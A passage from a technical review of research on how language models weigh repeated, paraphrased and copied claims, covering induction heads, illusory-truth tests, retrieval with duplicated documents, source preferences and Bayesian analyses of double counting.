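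Ratings also depended on the surrounding posts. Differences between feeds accounted for 25% of the variation, about as much as differences between the statements (24%). Repetition, the choice of model and the choice of scale together accounted for 6%. Bouleimen and colleagues suggest that a model's susceptibility depends more on how its developers trained it than on its size or family. That may be right, but the study can't separate these factors because its four models differ in all of them.

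### How repetition changes what a model predicts

Researchers understand how repetition affects the text a model produces much better than how it affects the model's truth ratings. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Components called attention heads bring information from earlier tokens to the current position. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes induction heads, which complete repeated patterns. If the text contains "closed in March" and "closed in" appears again later, an induction head finds the earlier passage and makes "March" more probable. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) still calls these heads a central copying mechanism in transformers, the standard design for language models.

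In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) gave a 750-million-parameter model up to 100 copies of the same sentence and measured the probability it assigned to each token. After one earlier copy, more than 90% of the tokens had become more probable. The probability kept rising with each copy until it levelled off, and it rose fastest for sentences that were likely to begin with.

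In *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2023) repeated the sentence "Answer is A" to a small LLaMA model. The probability that it would continue "Answer is" with "A" rose from 0.03 to almost 1. They found a likely cause in the training text. In a large sample of Wikipedia, the more often a word had already appeared in a passage, the more likely it was to appear again. A model must learn this pattern to predict such text well, and it then applies the pattern even to strings of random words.

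Such a pattern can also affect a model's verdict. In one of Yan and colleagues' examples, a prompt repeatedly followed the word "Answer:" with "True". A model with 65 billion parameters then answered "True" when asked whether a sentence about falling revenue was positive. The list of earlier ratings in the GPT-3 experiment is therefore a greater concern, because the model could have been influenced by the pattern of the ratings as well as by the statements.

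Models can copy from their context even when no phrase is repeated. *Llama See, Llama Do* (Niu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports that any token that had appeared in the context became more probable as the next one, including a single random word such as "Promotion". Probabilities typically rose 10 to 100 times, though most began below one in a thousand. The researchers call this contextual entrainment. False statements in the context had a stronger effect than true ones.

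Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, extended the finding to whole sentences in 26 models and showed that the effect can change answers. Llama-3.1-8B answered 79% of a set of factual questions correctly without context, but only 22% when a false statement came first, such as "Tokyo is part of France" before a question about which country Tokyo is in. The accuracy of a version trained to follow instructions fell from 79% to 55%. Switching off 2% to 4% of the attention heads roughly halved the rise in sentence probability, which is good evidence that these heads help cause it.

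Most of this work concerns repetition of identical words. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) reports that, besides the attention heads that copy tokens, models have a second set that copies whole words and their meanings. Disabling the token-copying heads made models paraphrase text they would otherwise have reproduced exactly. Paraphrased repetition could therefore also affect what a model predicts.

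### From a probable sentence to a true one

None of these mechanisms directly explains a higher truth rating. Repeating a claim makes its words more probable, but a model rating the claim has to produce a number, and repetition does not obviously make a 5 more probable than a 3. An explanation also needs a link between a claim's familiarity and the answer "true".

Repetition can make a model much more likely to copy a sentence while barely changing how true the model rates it. In Liu and Chu's experiments with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one appearance of a factual sentence made each of its tokens more than eight times as probable on average (geometric mean). Five appearances in the news feed raised the same model's truth ratings by only 0.10 on a seven-point scale.

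Griffin and colleagues suggest several reasons why repetition might affect a model's truth ratings. A model's internal activity may differ when it processes a statement it has already seen, and its training may have connected that difference to the word "true". This would roughly correspond to fluency in people. The model may instead reproduce a pattern in its training text, where people often treat frequently repeated statements as true. The effect could also be an accident of how the model generalises. Their experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

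The second explanation is especially relevant to the news feed experiment, which told the models to play a social media user. A model that rates repeated claims as truer in that role may be imitating a person who believes what keeps appearing in a feed. It might not do the same when asked to grade an answer.

Work on perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a model to predict, offers some evidence for a link resembling fluency. Repeated text has low perplexity because it is easier to predict. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) found that LLM judges gave higher scores to low-perplexity text than people did, whether or not the judge had written it. However, *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) found only a modest correlation, of about −0.3 to −0.4, between differences in perplexity and one judge's preferences between answers in different languages. Both papers studied which answers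 judges prefer, so they don't establish whether lower perplexity makes a model rate a claim as truer.

### Why this is not human fluency

Fluency in people depends on an imperfect memory that fades, while a model has nearly perfect access to repeated text as long as the text stays in its context. In *Humans and language models diverge when predicting repeating text*, Vaidya, Turek and Huth (2023) compared 100 people with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. The people and the model saw passages of 40 to 100 words two to four times in a row and had to predict the next word at certain points.

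On the first presentation of one passage, people and GPT-2 mostly predicted the same words well, with a correlation of 0.87. The correlation fell to 0.24 on the second presentation and 0.05 on the third. People improved modestly each time, while the model was nearly perfect after a single presentation. Vaidya and colleagues traced the difference to attention heads that behave like induction heads. When they changed one layer to favour recent words, the model's results became more like people's.

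Each further repetition adds less to people's truth ratings, and the probability a model assigns to a repeated sentence also levels off. This similarity is no reason to think that the same process causes both, because the model's probability measures what it will write next and levels off as it approaches its maximum. Niu and colleagues explicitly reject any such comparison between contextual entrainment and human cognition.

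Delay also affects models and people differently. Human memory fades gradually, whereas a model can refer to earlier text until it leaves the context, and then loses it entirely unless developers train the model on it. The explanation that people rate repeated claims as truer because they forget the source therefore does not carry over easily to a model that still has the original passage in its context.

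It is hard to predict from these mechanisms how larger models would behave. Yan and colleagues found that the effect of repetition on the next word grew with model size, up to 65 billion parameters. Liu and Chu found that a single appearance of an opinion had less effect in larger models. In Alibaba's Qwen3 family, one appearance made each token of the sentence about 50 times as probable in the smallest model and 29 times as probable in one with 32 billion parameters. For false factual statements, though, the effect grew slightly with size. The studies used different models and amounts of repetition, and neither measured truth ratings.

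There appears to be no published test of the illusory truth effect on a current leading model. The two direct tests cover one obsolete model and four small ones. Bouleimen and colleagues chose small models because these run quickly enough for large social simulations, and note that larger models, or models that reason at length before answering, might give different results. A broader study, *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), examines four families of bias in three models, but the data sets it uses cover problems such as anchoring and the order of options, not repeated claims.

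## Many documents saying the same thing

Many AI systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search component finds documents related to the question and adds them to the model's context for the model to base its answer on. This gives the model facts that its training text lacked, but the documents often disagree. Suppose a user asks whether a bridge closed in March, and the search finds six web pages that say it did and two that say it didn't. The model can't inspect the bridge, so it has to weigh the conflicting pages, usually with no record of which ones copied the others.

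When documents disagree, a model should sometimes give more than one answer. Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, use the example of a question about Michael Jordan's year of birth. Some documents may give 1963, for the basketball player, and others 1956, for a professor with the same name. A good answer includes both years but leaves out 1998, which another document gives by mistake.

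The number of documents supporting each answer affects which answers models give. Wang and colleagues gave Llama-3.3-70B 200 questions with two correct answers each. One answer had one supporting document, and the other had one to three. As the imbalance grew, accuracy fell by up to 8%, which they attribute to the model leaving out the answer with less support. In another test, where each correct answer had one supporting document and a false answer had up to three, accuracy fell by 46%.

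Counting the documents that agree makes sense if their authors worked separately, but not if they copied one another. Repetition can also affect which documents reach the model. *Masking or Mitigating?* (2026) describes a known bias in search components, which rank a document that mentions the key names often above one that contains the same facts but mentions the names less.

### Distinct documents against paraphrases

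In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, Naphade (2026) tested whether several different documents persuade a model more than several paraphrases of one document. Naphade's data set, GroupQA, has 1,635 yes/no questions on disputed topics, such as whether nuclear power counts as renewable, and 15,058 documents. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the questions. Naphade turned each question into a statement and its negation, searched Google for both, and kept the most relevant paragraph from each page. Language models labelled which side each paragraph supported, and 99 of 100 labels checked by hand were correct.

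Each model first answered without any documents. It then received up to ten documents that all supported the opposite answer. These were either distinct web paragraphs or another model's paraphrases of a single paragraph. The flip rate is the share of questions on which the model changed its answer. The last two columns give the average number of documents needed to change the answer, counting only the questions where it changed.

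| Model | Flip rate, distinct | Flip rate, paraphrased | Documents needed, distinct | Documents needed, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% | 1.52 | 2.01 |
| Gemini-2.5-FL | 63.7% | 75.6% | 1.44 | 2.24 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.9% | 69.8% | 1.27 | 1.67 |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 73.7% | 1.34 | 1.95 |

Paraphrases changed more answers than distinct documents did in all four models. In Llama-3.1-70B, distinct documents changed more answers when the model received only one or two, but paraphrases overtook them as the number grew. Distinct documents may have led early because a second one can add an argument that the first lacked, while a paraphrase only restates an argument that has already failed to change the model's answer. Naphade suggests that the later reversal occurs because models treat a large amount of repetition as if it were consensus, and compares this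 to the illusory truth effect.

Step-by-step reasoning moved the average probability of "yes" by less than half a percentage point. However, Naphade told the models to reason only after they had answered, so they may have been defending their first answer. The comparison also did not separate paraphrases from distinct documents, so it does not show whether a model that reasons before answering would discount repetition.

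The models' explanations did not reliably identify what had influenced them. Naphade prompted Llama-3.1-70B to identify the document whose removal would most change its decision, then removed each document in turn to check. The model was right on 26% of 200 questions, compared with about 11% expected from guessing.

### When the other side is already present

The flip rates above come from one-sided sets of documents. In another experiment, Naphade gave the models one document for each side before adding more on one side. The models changed their answers much less often and needed more documents to do so.

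In Llama-3.1-70B, opposing evidence also weakened the advantage of repetition. Each further paraphrase added less than before, and distinct documents kept more of their influence. Smaller models did not follow this pattern consistently, and in some cases paraphrases still had more effect on them. Naphade concludes that models partly discount repetition when opposing evidence is present, and recommends that search systems look for dissenting documents.

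This experiment is closer to a debate, where the judge always has arguments for both sides. But only one model showed the result consistently. A simpler explanation for the general fall in flip rates is that the model still had at least one document supporting its original answer. Order also mattered slightly, as Llama-3.1-70B was 3.5% more likely to keep its original answer if the document supporting it came first.

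### Why the paraphrases may have won

Naphade's prompts numbered the documents but gave no sources, so a model might reasonably have treated paragraphs with different wording as independent evidence. That mistake alone would make ten paraphrases only as persuasive as ten distinct documents, so something else must have made the paraphrases more persuasive.

The paraphrases may have been clearer than the distinct paragraphs, but clarity doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because in Llama-3.1-70B a single paraphrase did worse than a single original paragraph. A program had cut the distinct paragraphs out of web pages, and the labelling models rated three quarters of them as weak evidence. One of the paper's examples of evidence against the economic benefits of diamond mining is an entry from a reference list. A model that rewrites one relevant paragraph several times may produce better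 text than such fragments.

The test may also have run out of distinct documents for some questions. GroupQA averages about 4.6 paragraphs per side, but the test used as many as ten. Naphade does not explain what happened when a question had too few. If the distinct series ended early while the paraphrases continued, the model had more chances to change its answer in the paraphrase condition. This could produce the crossover even if each paraphrase had little effect.

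Some of the differences may also be due to chance. The flip tests used 200 questions, and the paper gives no margins of error. If the two conditions had used separate sets of 200 questions, chance could easily produce differences of up to about nine points, and only Gemini's difference of 11.9 points is clearly larger. The margin should be narrower because both conditions used the same questions. All four models changed in the same direction, but their results come from the same data set, so they are not four independent confirmations.

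Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026), in *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, found no such advantage for paraphrases. They asked four models 1,900 questions about invented events, so that the answers had to come from the documents. The models received one to five documents that supported the correct answer and none that opposed it. The documents were exact copies, paraphrases, or different accounts such as a news story and a blog post. The table shows how often two of the models answered correctly.

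| Documents | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| One original | 72.6% | 68.9% |
| One paraphrase | 66.9% | 66.7% |
| Five exact copies | 72.1% | 68.2% |
| Five paraphrases | 71.6% | 67.7% |
| Five different accounts | 87.8% | 80.1% |

A single paraphrase did worse than the original in all four models, which also counts against the idea that paraphrases are clearer. But the comparison with GroupQA is imperfect, because Ross and colleagues asked for specific facts, usually two or three words long. Rewording can make a fact less precise even when it makes an argument easier to follow.

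The tasks also measure different things. In Ross and colleagues' experiment, a model failed when it couldn't find the answer in the text, and repeating an unclear passage five times doesn't make it easier to read. In GroupQA, the model already had an answer, and the documents had to change it. Repetition may therefore do little to help a model find a fact but still influence its choice between competing answers.

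GroupQA is better evidence that paraphrases can change a model's answer than that paraphrases persuade models more than distinct documents do. The second claim rests on one single-author study and needs to be replicated with equal numbers of paraphrases and distinct documents of similar quality.

The paper's claim that larger models change their beliefs less is also unreliable. The paper reports an average shift of 0.0074 for Llama-3.1-70B, but its fitted curve predicts about 0.12 for a model of that size. The reported shift is close to the change in the average answer, from 0.681 to 0.688, in which shifts towards "yes" and "no" cancel out.

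### A repeated source against a better one

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested repetition more directly by naming the sources. They gave 13 open-weight models pairs of tables about fictional people, places and organisations. The tables in each pair differed in only one detail, such as whether Sarah Kim was born in 1986 or 1987. The model had to choose between the two values, and nothing else in the tables made either more plausible.

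The researchers measured how much source names changed this choice:

source preference = probability of an answer with sources named − probability of the same answer without them

If a model gives the first table's answer a probability of 50% when no sources are named and 70% when that table is attributed to a government registry, its preference for the registry is 20 percentage points. Averaging over thousands of pairs and showing each pair in both orders prevent a tendency to choose the first table from distorting the result.

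Eleven of the 13 models preferred both government agencies and newspapers to individuals and social media users. Overall, government ranked first, newspapers second and the two kinds of individual source last. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan et al., 2026) reports that such preferences can outweigh the content, even when models are prompted to avoid them.

Schuster and colleagues then tested one government table against social media sources in three arrangements. The results table shows how far each arrangement moved the models' source preference on average, relative to a baseline of one government table against one social media table.

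| Support for the social media answer | Change |
|---|---|
| The same user's table appears twice | 30.04 points |
| Two users each have an identical table | 33.90 points |
| One table names both users | 6.17 points |

When one user's table appeared twice, all 13 models came to prefer its answer over the government's. Adding a second user's name moved them by only about 6 points when the table appeared once and about 4 points when it appeared twice. The models therefore responded much more to the second copy of the text than to the second person. Repetition also swayed the models when the table had no source.

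This is clearer evidence of double counting than GroupQA, because the prompt told the models that both copies came from the same user. The second copy should not have changed their answers. With two users, some change may be reasonable, since they could have checked the information separately. Finding out how large the change should be would require experiments that compute the correct probability.

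The setting also makes the effect of repetition unusually strong. The models had no other reason to choose either answer, and in these tests they had to pick one without reasoning step by step.

### Copies, outlets and wording

Metales and colleagues studied whether seeing where a report came from changes how models respond to copying. They gave four LLM judges 80 false claims about invented people, in reports from invented news outlets, and asked whether each claim was true. The judges accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates, because they had no way to tell which claims were true. The results therefore show how much the judges trusted the reports, rather than how well they could detect false claims.

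| Share of false claims accepted | Llama 3.2 3B | phi4 14B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
| Three copies, one outlet | 0% | 62% | 100% | 61% |
| Three copies, three outlets | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| Three wordings, three outlets | 34% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Three copies, with a note that they share one source | 74% | 82% | 79% | 0% |

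The number of outlets affected Llama 3.2's acceptance, but repetition within one outlet did not. Repetition alone raised phi4's acceptance, and more outlets raised it further. Gemini 2.5 Flash already accepted a single report, so more copies could do little to change its answer.

When the judges could answer "unsure" as well as true or false, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 11% of the claims after one report and 59% after three identical ones. In the true/false version, the rise was only from 64% to 76%, which was not statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Pro often had to guess after one report in that version, which hid much of the effect of the copies.

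More copies did not always persuade the judges further. With ten copies, Llama 3.2 accepted 44% of the claims and phi4 accepted 50%, both lower than with three. The longer prompt doesn't explain phi4's drop, since phi4 accepted 93% when three copies appeared alongside seven unrelated reports.

A note telling the judges that the reports came from one wire story worked only for the Gemini models, and Gemini 2.5 Pro overcorrected. It rejected every claim, true or false, although it had accepted most claims when given a single report and no note. When it could answer "unsure", it always did. The note seems to have worked as a general warning rather than an instruction to count the reports as one.

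### Removing copies before the model reads them

If a model can't discount copies itself, a developer can remove them from its context. Metales and colleagues tried this with a stream of real news articles into which they had inserted claims. A program grouped the articles that seemed to copy one another, and the judge received only one article from each group. Phi4 went from accepting 57% of copied lies to accepting 9%, while its acceptance of true claims fell by 2.4 percentage points. Llama 3.2's acceptance of true claims fell by about 10 points, because repetition had been persuading it of those too. The drop in accepted lies is partly a result of the test's design, since the researchers had used the same program to find the groups of copies.

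Copies are harder to remove once someone has reworded them. The text-matching program found 92% of lightly edited reprints, but none of 200 articles that a language model had rewritten. A second test, which checks the later article for new names, figures and quotations, caught 91% of phi4's rewrites, but only 17% of the cases in which journalists had used the same source and added their own material. Any rule for removing duplicates, including one for debates, would have the same problem with paraphrased arguments.

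Wang and colleagues leave the copies in but give each document to a separate run of the model. Each run answers from its own document, and another run compares the answers and writes a summary. The first runs then revise their answers using the summary, for up to three rounds. Because each run starts with only one document, the number of similar documents has less influence at first. On a test with conflicting false information, this raised Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy from 27.3% to 43.1%. On Wang and colleagues' harder test, which also included ambiguous questions and irrelevant documents, accuracy rose only from 32.6% to 34.4%.

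### Training a model to ignore repetition

Schuster and colleagues first tried an instruction. They told the models to assess the credibility of the sources and not to let simple repetition influence their choice. This weakened the effect, but only the largest Llama model returned to its original ranking of sources. They then trained Gemma-3-4B, one of their smallest models, to give the same answer with and without repetition:

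1. They wrote 1,500 prompts with conflicting tables from newspapers and private individuals, and made a second version of each in which one table appeared twice.
2. They kept one copy of the model fixed as a "teacher". A second copy, the "student", had a small set of extra parameters that training could change.
3. The teacher answered the prompt without repetition. The student answered both versions, and training pushed both of its answers towards the teacher's.
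4. A final 200 training steps used only prompts without repetition, to restore more of the original source preferences.

In the third step, training reduces this quantity:

loss = 0.2 × D(teacher, student without repetition) + 0.8 × D(teacher, student with repetition)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities match and grows as they differ more. Suppose the teacher gives the newspaper's answer a probability of 70%. The student starts out identical to the teacher, so it also gives 70% when each table appears once, and the first term is zero. If repeating the other table lowers the student's probability to 40%, D is about 0.18 and the loss is about 0.15. Training reduces the loss by moving the student's probability back towards 70%.

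The researchers tested the student on new entities, with government and social media sources not seen in training. They also added a prompt telling it to consider the sources' credibility. The table gives results in points of source preference, averaged over seven training runs.

| Comparison | Effect of repetition, before | After | Preference for government, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
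| Government against no source | 45.9 | 9.55 | 29.6 | 21.5 |
| Government against social media | 33.2 | 7.2 | 3.4 | 9.1 |

The effect of repetition fell by 79.2% in the first comparison and 78.3% in the second. The model kept 72.5% of its preference for government sources over no source. Its preference for government sources over social media nearly tripled, so the method changed how the model judged sources as well as how it responded to repetition. Because these results combine the training with the credibility prompt, they don't show how much each contributed.

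Each training run takes less than an hour on one graphics processor but requires access to the model's parameters. Schuster and colleagues tested the method on one small model and one type of question, and they caution that it might not work on more realistic documents. The method also uses the teacher's source preferences as its standard, whether or not they are justified.

A larger risk is that the model learns to ignore real agreement. After training, it answered prompts with two identical tables, one per user, more like prompts with a single table naming both users. That is an improvement if the second user copied the first. But if the two users checked Sarah Kim's date of birth independently, the second table is new evidence, and nothing in the training prompts would teach the model to recognise it.

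## Copied evidence measured against the correct probability

A flip rate shows how often added text changed a model's answer, but not whether the changes were mistakes. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) point out in *What Counts as Evidence?* that a changed answer also doesn't show what caused the change. The model may not notice that two reports share an origin, or may notice but give it no weight. It may also take the shared origin into account but respond more strongly to something else, such as which report came last.

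An experimenter must know the correct answer to call a change an error. A model can get that answer wrong in two opposite ways. Suppose the model starts at even odds and receives ten reports that agree, each right 65% of the time.

| | Counting copies as new | Discounting new evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Where the reports come from | Nine copy the first | Ten separate investigations |
| What the model does | Treats them as ten reports | Treats them as one report |
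| The model's answer | 99.8% | 65% |
| Correct answer | 65% | 99.8% |

A test that only counts changes of answer can't detect the second error, because a model that discounts too much changes its answer less often and so looks better.

In *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, Bara (2026) simulated the first error by having many agents pass on a single piece of evidence. Probabilities calculated as if the reports were independent quickly became less accurate as the number of reports grew. Because Bara built the dependence into the simulation, the results show how large the error can get but not whether language models make it.

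### Six reports from two sources

Shao and colleagues built a task in which the model must give the probability that a hidden state is 1 rather than 0. Two sources each take one reading of the state, and either reading may be wrong. Each source then sends three reports of its reading, and random noise may flip any of them. The prompt states all the probabilities involved and labels every report with its source, so the correct answer can be calculated.

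Every report is right 65% of the time, but the researchers varied where the errors came from. At a correlation of 0, the source's reading is always right and errors arise independently in each report. At a correlation of 1, the reports repeat the reading exactly, so they are wrong only when the reading is wrong. At the other two levels, 0.3 and 0.6, both kinds of error occur.

One case in the paper has even prior odds and a correlation of 0.3. Source F sends 1, 1, 1 and source B sends 1, 0, 1. Each source's reading is right with probability 0.749, and each report flips it with probability 0.1988. The probability of source F's three reports is then:

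if the state is 1: 0.749 × 0.8012³ + 0.251 × 0.1988³ ≈ 0.387

if the state is 0: 0.251 × 0.8012³ + 0.749 × 0.1988³ ≈ 0.135

Their likelihood ratio is about 2.87. The same calculation for source B gives 1.86, the same as for a single report of 1 (0.65 / 0.35), because one of its 1s cancels the 0. Multiplying the two ratios gives odds of 5.33 to 1, so the correct probability is 84%.

A model that treats all six reports as independent reaches 92%, while one that counts only the earliest report from each source reaches 78%, because both of those reports were 1. If source B's 0 had been its earliest report, the second model would have reached 50%, although the correct answer would still be 84%.

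### How the models weighed the reports

Shao and colleagues gave 2,976 such cases to four commercial models: Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The table shows how much weight each model gave to three agreeing reports from one source when it had no advice about copies. A weight of 1 equals one independent report.

| Correlation | Correct weight | Opus 5.5 and Sol | Haiku 5.5 | Luna |
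|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.91 | 0.79 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 1.70 | 2.64 | 0.67 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 1.27 | 2.18 | 0.78 |
| 1 (pure copies) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.91 | 0.12 |

Opus 5.5 and Sol gave almost exactly the correct probability in nearly every case. Haiku 5.5 gave agreeing reports too much weight at every level, and it treated three pure copies almost as three separate reports. Luna gave agreeing reports too little weight, and its most common answer was the prior probability, as if it had received no reports.

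Two older open-weight models overcounted even more. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B gave three pure copies a weight of 3.38, and Google's Gemma-3-27B gave them 5.51. Both figures are higher than the weight of three fully independent reports.

The researchers also replaced one report with either a new report, an exact copy or a paraphrase, and labelled its origin in the prompt. Opus 5.5 and Sol gave the new report the right weight and treated copies and paraphrases almost identically. The labels identified the copying, so the models did not have to detect it.

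The differences between the four commercial models may come more from how much they reasoned than from how they generally respond to repetition. Opus 5.5 and Sol ran with low reasoning, while Haiku 5.5 and Luna ran with reasoning switched off. Haiku 5.5 could still write out some working before its answer. When a later prompt allowed only the answer, its number of correct probabilities fell from 375 to 75 out of 998. The two runs took place at different times, so the change in wording may not explain the whole drop.

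The best scores also depended on the prompt containing every number. In another follow-up, the researchers removed the exact noise levels and correlation and described the dependence in words. Opus 5.5 then matched the full-information answer in 319 of 998 cases and Sol in 435, whereas both had matched it in all 998 before. Some of this loss was unavoidable, because the new prompt lacked the information needed to calculate that answer. Real documents also seldom state how strongly their errors are correlated.

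### Obeying a count-once rule and getting closer to the correct answer

A common remedy for double counting is to tell the model to count each source once. Shao and colleagues tested a version that told the model to use only the earliest original report from each source. They measured how closely the model followed the rule and, separately, whether its answer moved closer to the correct probability.

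The rule is exactly right for pure copies but discards evidence in every other case. The table compares it with counting every report and shows how the rule affected Haiku 5.5. The figures are root-mean-square errors relative to the correct probability, in percentage points.

| Correlation | Counting every report | Counting the earliest only | Haiku 5.5, no instruction | Haiku 5.5, told to count once |
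|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 21 | 12 | 21 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 15 | 14 | 16 |
| 0.6 | 14 | 11 | 15 | 11 |
| 1 (pure copies) | 17 | 0 | 18 | 3 |

Haiku 5.5 followed the rule closely at every level, so its error became roughly equal to the rule's. The instruction helped when the reports were mostly copies and hurt when they were mostly new.

Opus 5.5 and Sol followed the rule almost perfectly, even though it could only make their answers less accurate. When the reports had separate errors, both models matched the rule's output in all 744 cases. Their typical error rose from less than one point to 21 points.

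Luna shows the reverse. At the same correlation of 0, it matched the rule in only 165 of 744 cases, and in 164 of those the rule happened to give the prior probability, which Luna tended to repeat anyway. Its typical error still fell from 28 points to 25. Shao and colleagues explain this by splitting the average squared error after the instruction into three parts:

error after the instruction = the rule's error + the squared departure from the rule + 2 × the average of (departure × the rule's miss)

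For Luna, this is 0.0441 + 0.0341 − 0.0134 = 0.0648, down from 0.0789 before the instruction. The last term is negative because when Luna departed from the rule, it tended to move towards the correct answer.

The rule loses accuracy partly because it keeps each source's earliest report, whatever it contains. Taking the majority of each source's three reports would also count the source once, with typical errors of 14, 7, 3 and 0 points at the four levels. The researchers calculated these errors but did not test the majority rule as an instruction to the models.

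A gentler note explained that copies add nothing and warned against both overcounting and undercounting. It did almost no harm to any of the commercial models, but it corrected Haiku 5.5 much less when the reports were pure copies. Listing the reports under their sources, with no instruction, made little difference to the four models on average.

Developers rarely know the correct probability. Shao and colleagues show that developers can still test an instruction on questions whose true answers they know. For each question, they square the difference between the model's probability and the outcome (1 or 0), with and without the instruction, and then compare the averages. The unavoidable uncertainty is the same in both averages, so it cancels out. The test has to use the model and prompt that the developer plans to deploy, because the same instruction helped one model and harmed another.

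### Information about sources can weaken new evidence

Shao and colleagues closely compare their task with that of Gao, Li and colleagues (2026), whose *Copies or Sources?* studies systems in which one model combines the reports of several others. *Copies or Sources?* also compares models with an exact Bayesian answer, but its sensors have independent errors and its restatements add no information, so counting each source once is correct. Shao and colleagues add reports that are partly new.

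According to Shao and colleagues, *Copies or Sources?* also found that statements about sources can slightly weaken the effect of documents that are not copies. The reduction was 0.04 to 0.12 in log odds, so a set of documents that would otherwise have moved a model from 50% to 75% would move it to about 73% or 74%.

Zhang and colleagues found a larger effect of the same kind. In their fictional cases, the model must decide questions such as which cabinet holds a binder. Messengers pass on original records, and the prompt shows which record each message cites. The researchers first repeated a message, then had a second messenger cite the same record, and finally had the second messenger cite a separate record that supported the same answer. At each step, they measured how many percentage points the model's choices moved towards that answer.

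GPT-5.4 came close to the ideal, moving 2.7 points after repetition and 75 points when the second messenger cited a separate record. Claude Opus 4.7 moved 17.3 points after repetition alone. GPT-6 Sol moved 23 points away from the repeated answer, which is also a mistake because a copy gives no reason to trust a claim less. How far a model should move after a separate record is harder to judge because these cases have no calculated correct probability.

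Zhang and colleagues then gave three Qwen models the same facts in different formats. One version restated in prose who had reported what and from which record. Another set out the facts as a ledger, and a third added an instruction to the ledger to consider each source's reliability and not to treat repeated reports of the same evidence as independent. The table shows how many points a separate record moved each model's answer.

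| Model | Original prompt | Facts restated | Ledger | Ledger and rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 35.0 | 14.4 | 36.2 | 58.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 59.4 | 44.8 | 54.2 | 73.4 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 28.6 | 14.8 | 25.4 | 44.8 |

Restating the facts made all three models respond less to a separate record, even though the text identified it as separate. Adding the rule to the ledger made them respond more to it. A rule about copies therefore doesn't have to suppress new evidence if it also explains how to treat independent reports.

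Another side effect of the restatement was that repeating a message moved Qwen3.5-27B's choices 26 points away from the repeated answer. With the original prompt, repetition had moved them by about one point.

Metales and colleagues found a more extreme case of over-discounting. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected every claim when given a note about a shared source. With a table that listed each report's outlet and original source but included no instruction, it accepted only 1% of the false claims, compared with 64% after a single report. The experiment gave no correct probability for these claims, but two extra copies are no reason to trust a report less than when it appeared alone. Phi4 accepted 88% with the same table, close to the 90% it accepted without the table.

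### Recognising a shared source without using it

Models sometimes overcount even when they can identify a shared source. Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026), in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, tested this with medical trials, which often produce several publications. In one example, the claim was that the drug erenumab reduces migraines, and the model first saw the main report of a trial called STRIVE. In one prompt, the model then had to choose which of two further papers came from an independent trial. In a separate prompt, it received one further paper and had to assess the combined evidence.

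OpenAI's GPT-5.5 identified the independent trial in all ten attempts for each of three claims. But when it assessed the evidence, it marked a later paper from the original trial, based on the same patients, as independent support in all five attempts for each claim. It correctly treated exact repeats as duplicates or as no change in all 45 control runs.

GPT-5.5 stopped making this error when instructed to group papers by trial. On two further claims, the instruction reduced its errors from four in five attempts to none, and the model still counted the independent trial every time. Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B made the error in every attempt even with the instruction.

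The evidence is narrow because the 15 attempts covered only three claims. The study also has no correct probability to compare with the model's confidence. A later paper from the same trial can add useful information, such as longer follow-up, so a small rise in confidence would not have been an error. The researchers therefore scored whether the model labelled the paper as independent.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar gap for reliability. In 99.5% of cases, Qwen3.8-27B correctly identified which of two sources had the better record, but swapping the records never changed its choice.

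### A model's first answer and the messages that follow

In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, Kawada and Kellis (2026) studied what happens when a model has a tentative answer and then receives a suggestion. In one example, the correct answer to 4 × 28 + 15 is 127, but a calculator reports 137. They separately measured whether a model could solve the problem, whether it could judge the suggested answer, and whether it adopted the suggestion. In logic problems, models adopted suggestions that they had correctly rejected in the judging task 93% to 100% of the time.

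They describe the effect of a message with an equation for the odds of the suggested answer against an alternative:

log of final odds = w × log of initial odds + t

Here t is the push from the message, and w is the weight the model keeps on its initial view. Bayes' rule requires w to be 1. On arithmetic problems, Kawada and Kellis measured w between 0.20 and 0.65, so the models gave their initial view too little weight.

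With repeated messages, the equation applies again each time, and the result of one step becomes the starting point for the next. Suppose w is 0.5, the model starts at even odds, and each message has a likelihood ratio of 3. If the push stays the same, the equation gives these results:

| Agreeing messages | Model's answer | Correct if independent | Correct if copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
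| 2 | 84% | 90% | 75% |
| 3 | 87% | 96% | 75% |
| 10 | 90% | Over 99.99% | 75% |

The same habit thus leads the model to give independent messages too little weight and copies too much. Its answer also levels off at 90%, because each new message halves the accumulated effect of the earlier ones.

Kawada and Kellis report that, as the equation predicts, agreeing messages in sequence had a smaller combined effect than the sum of their separate effects, and the order of messages affected the result. A smaller response to a second message is not evidence that a model has recognised a copy, because the equation predicts the same for independent messages. If a model did discount a copy specifically, the push t would have to be smaller for that message.

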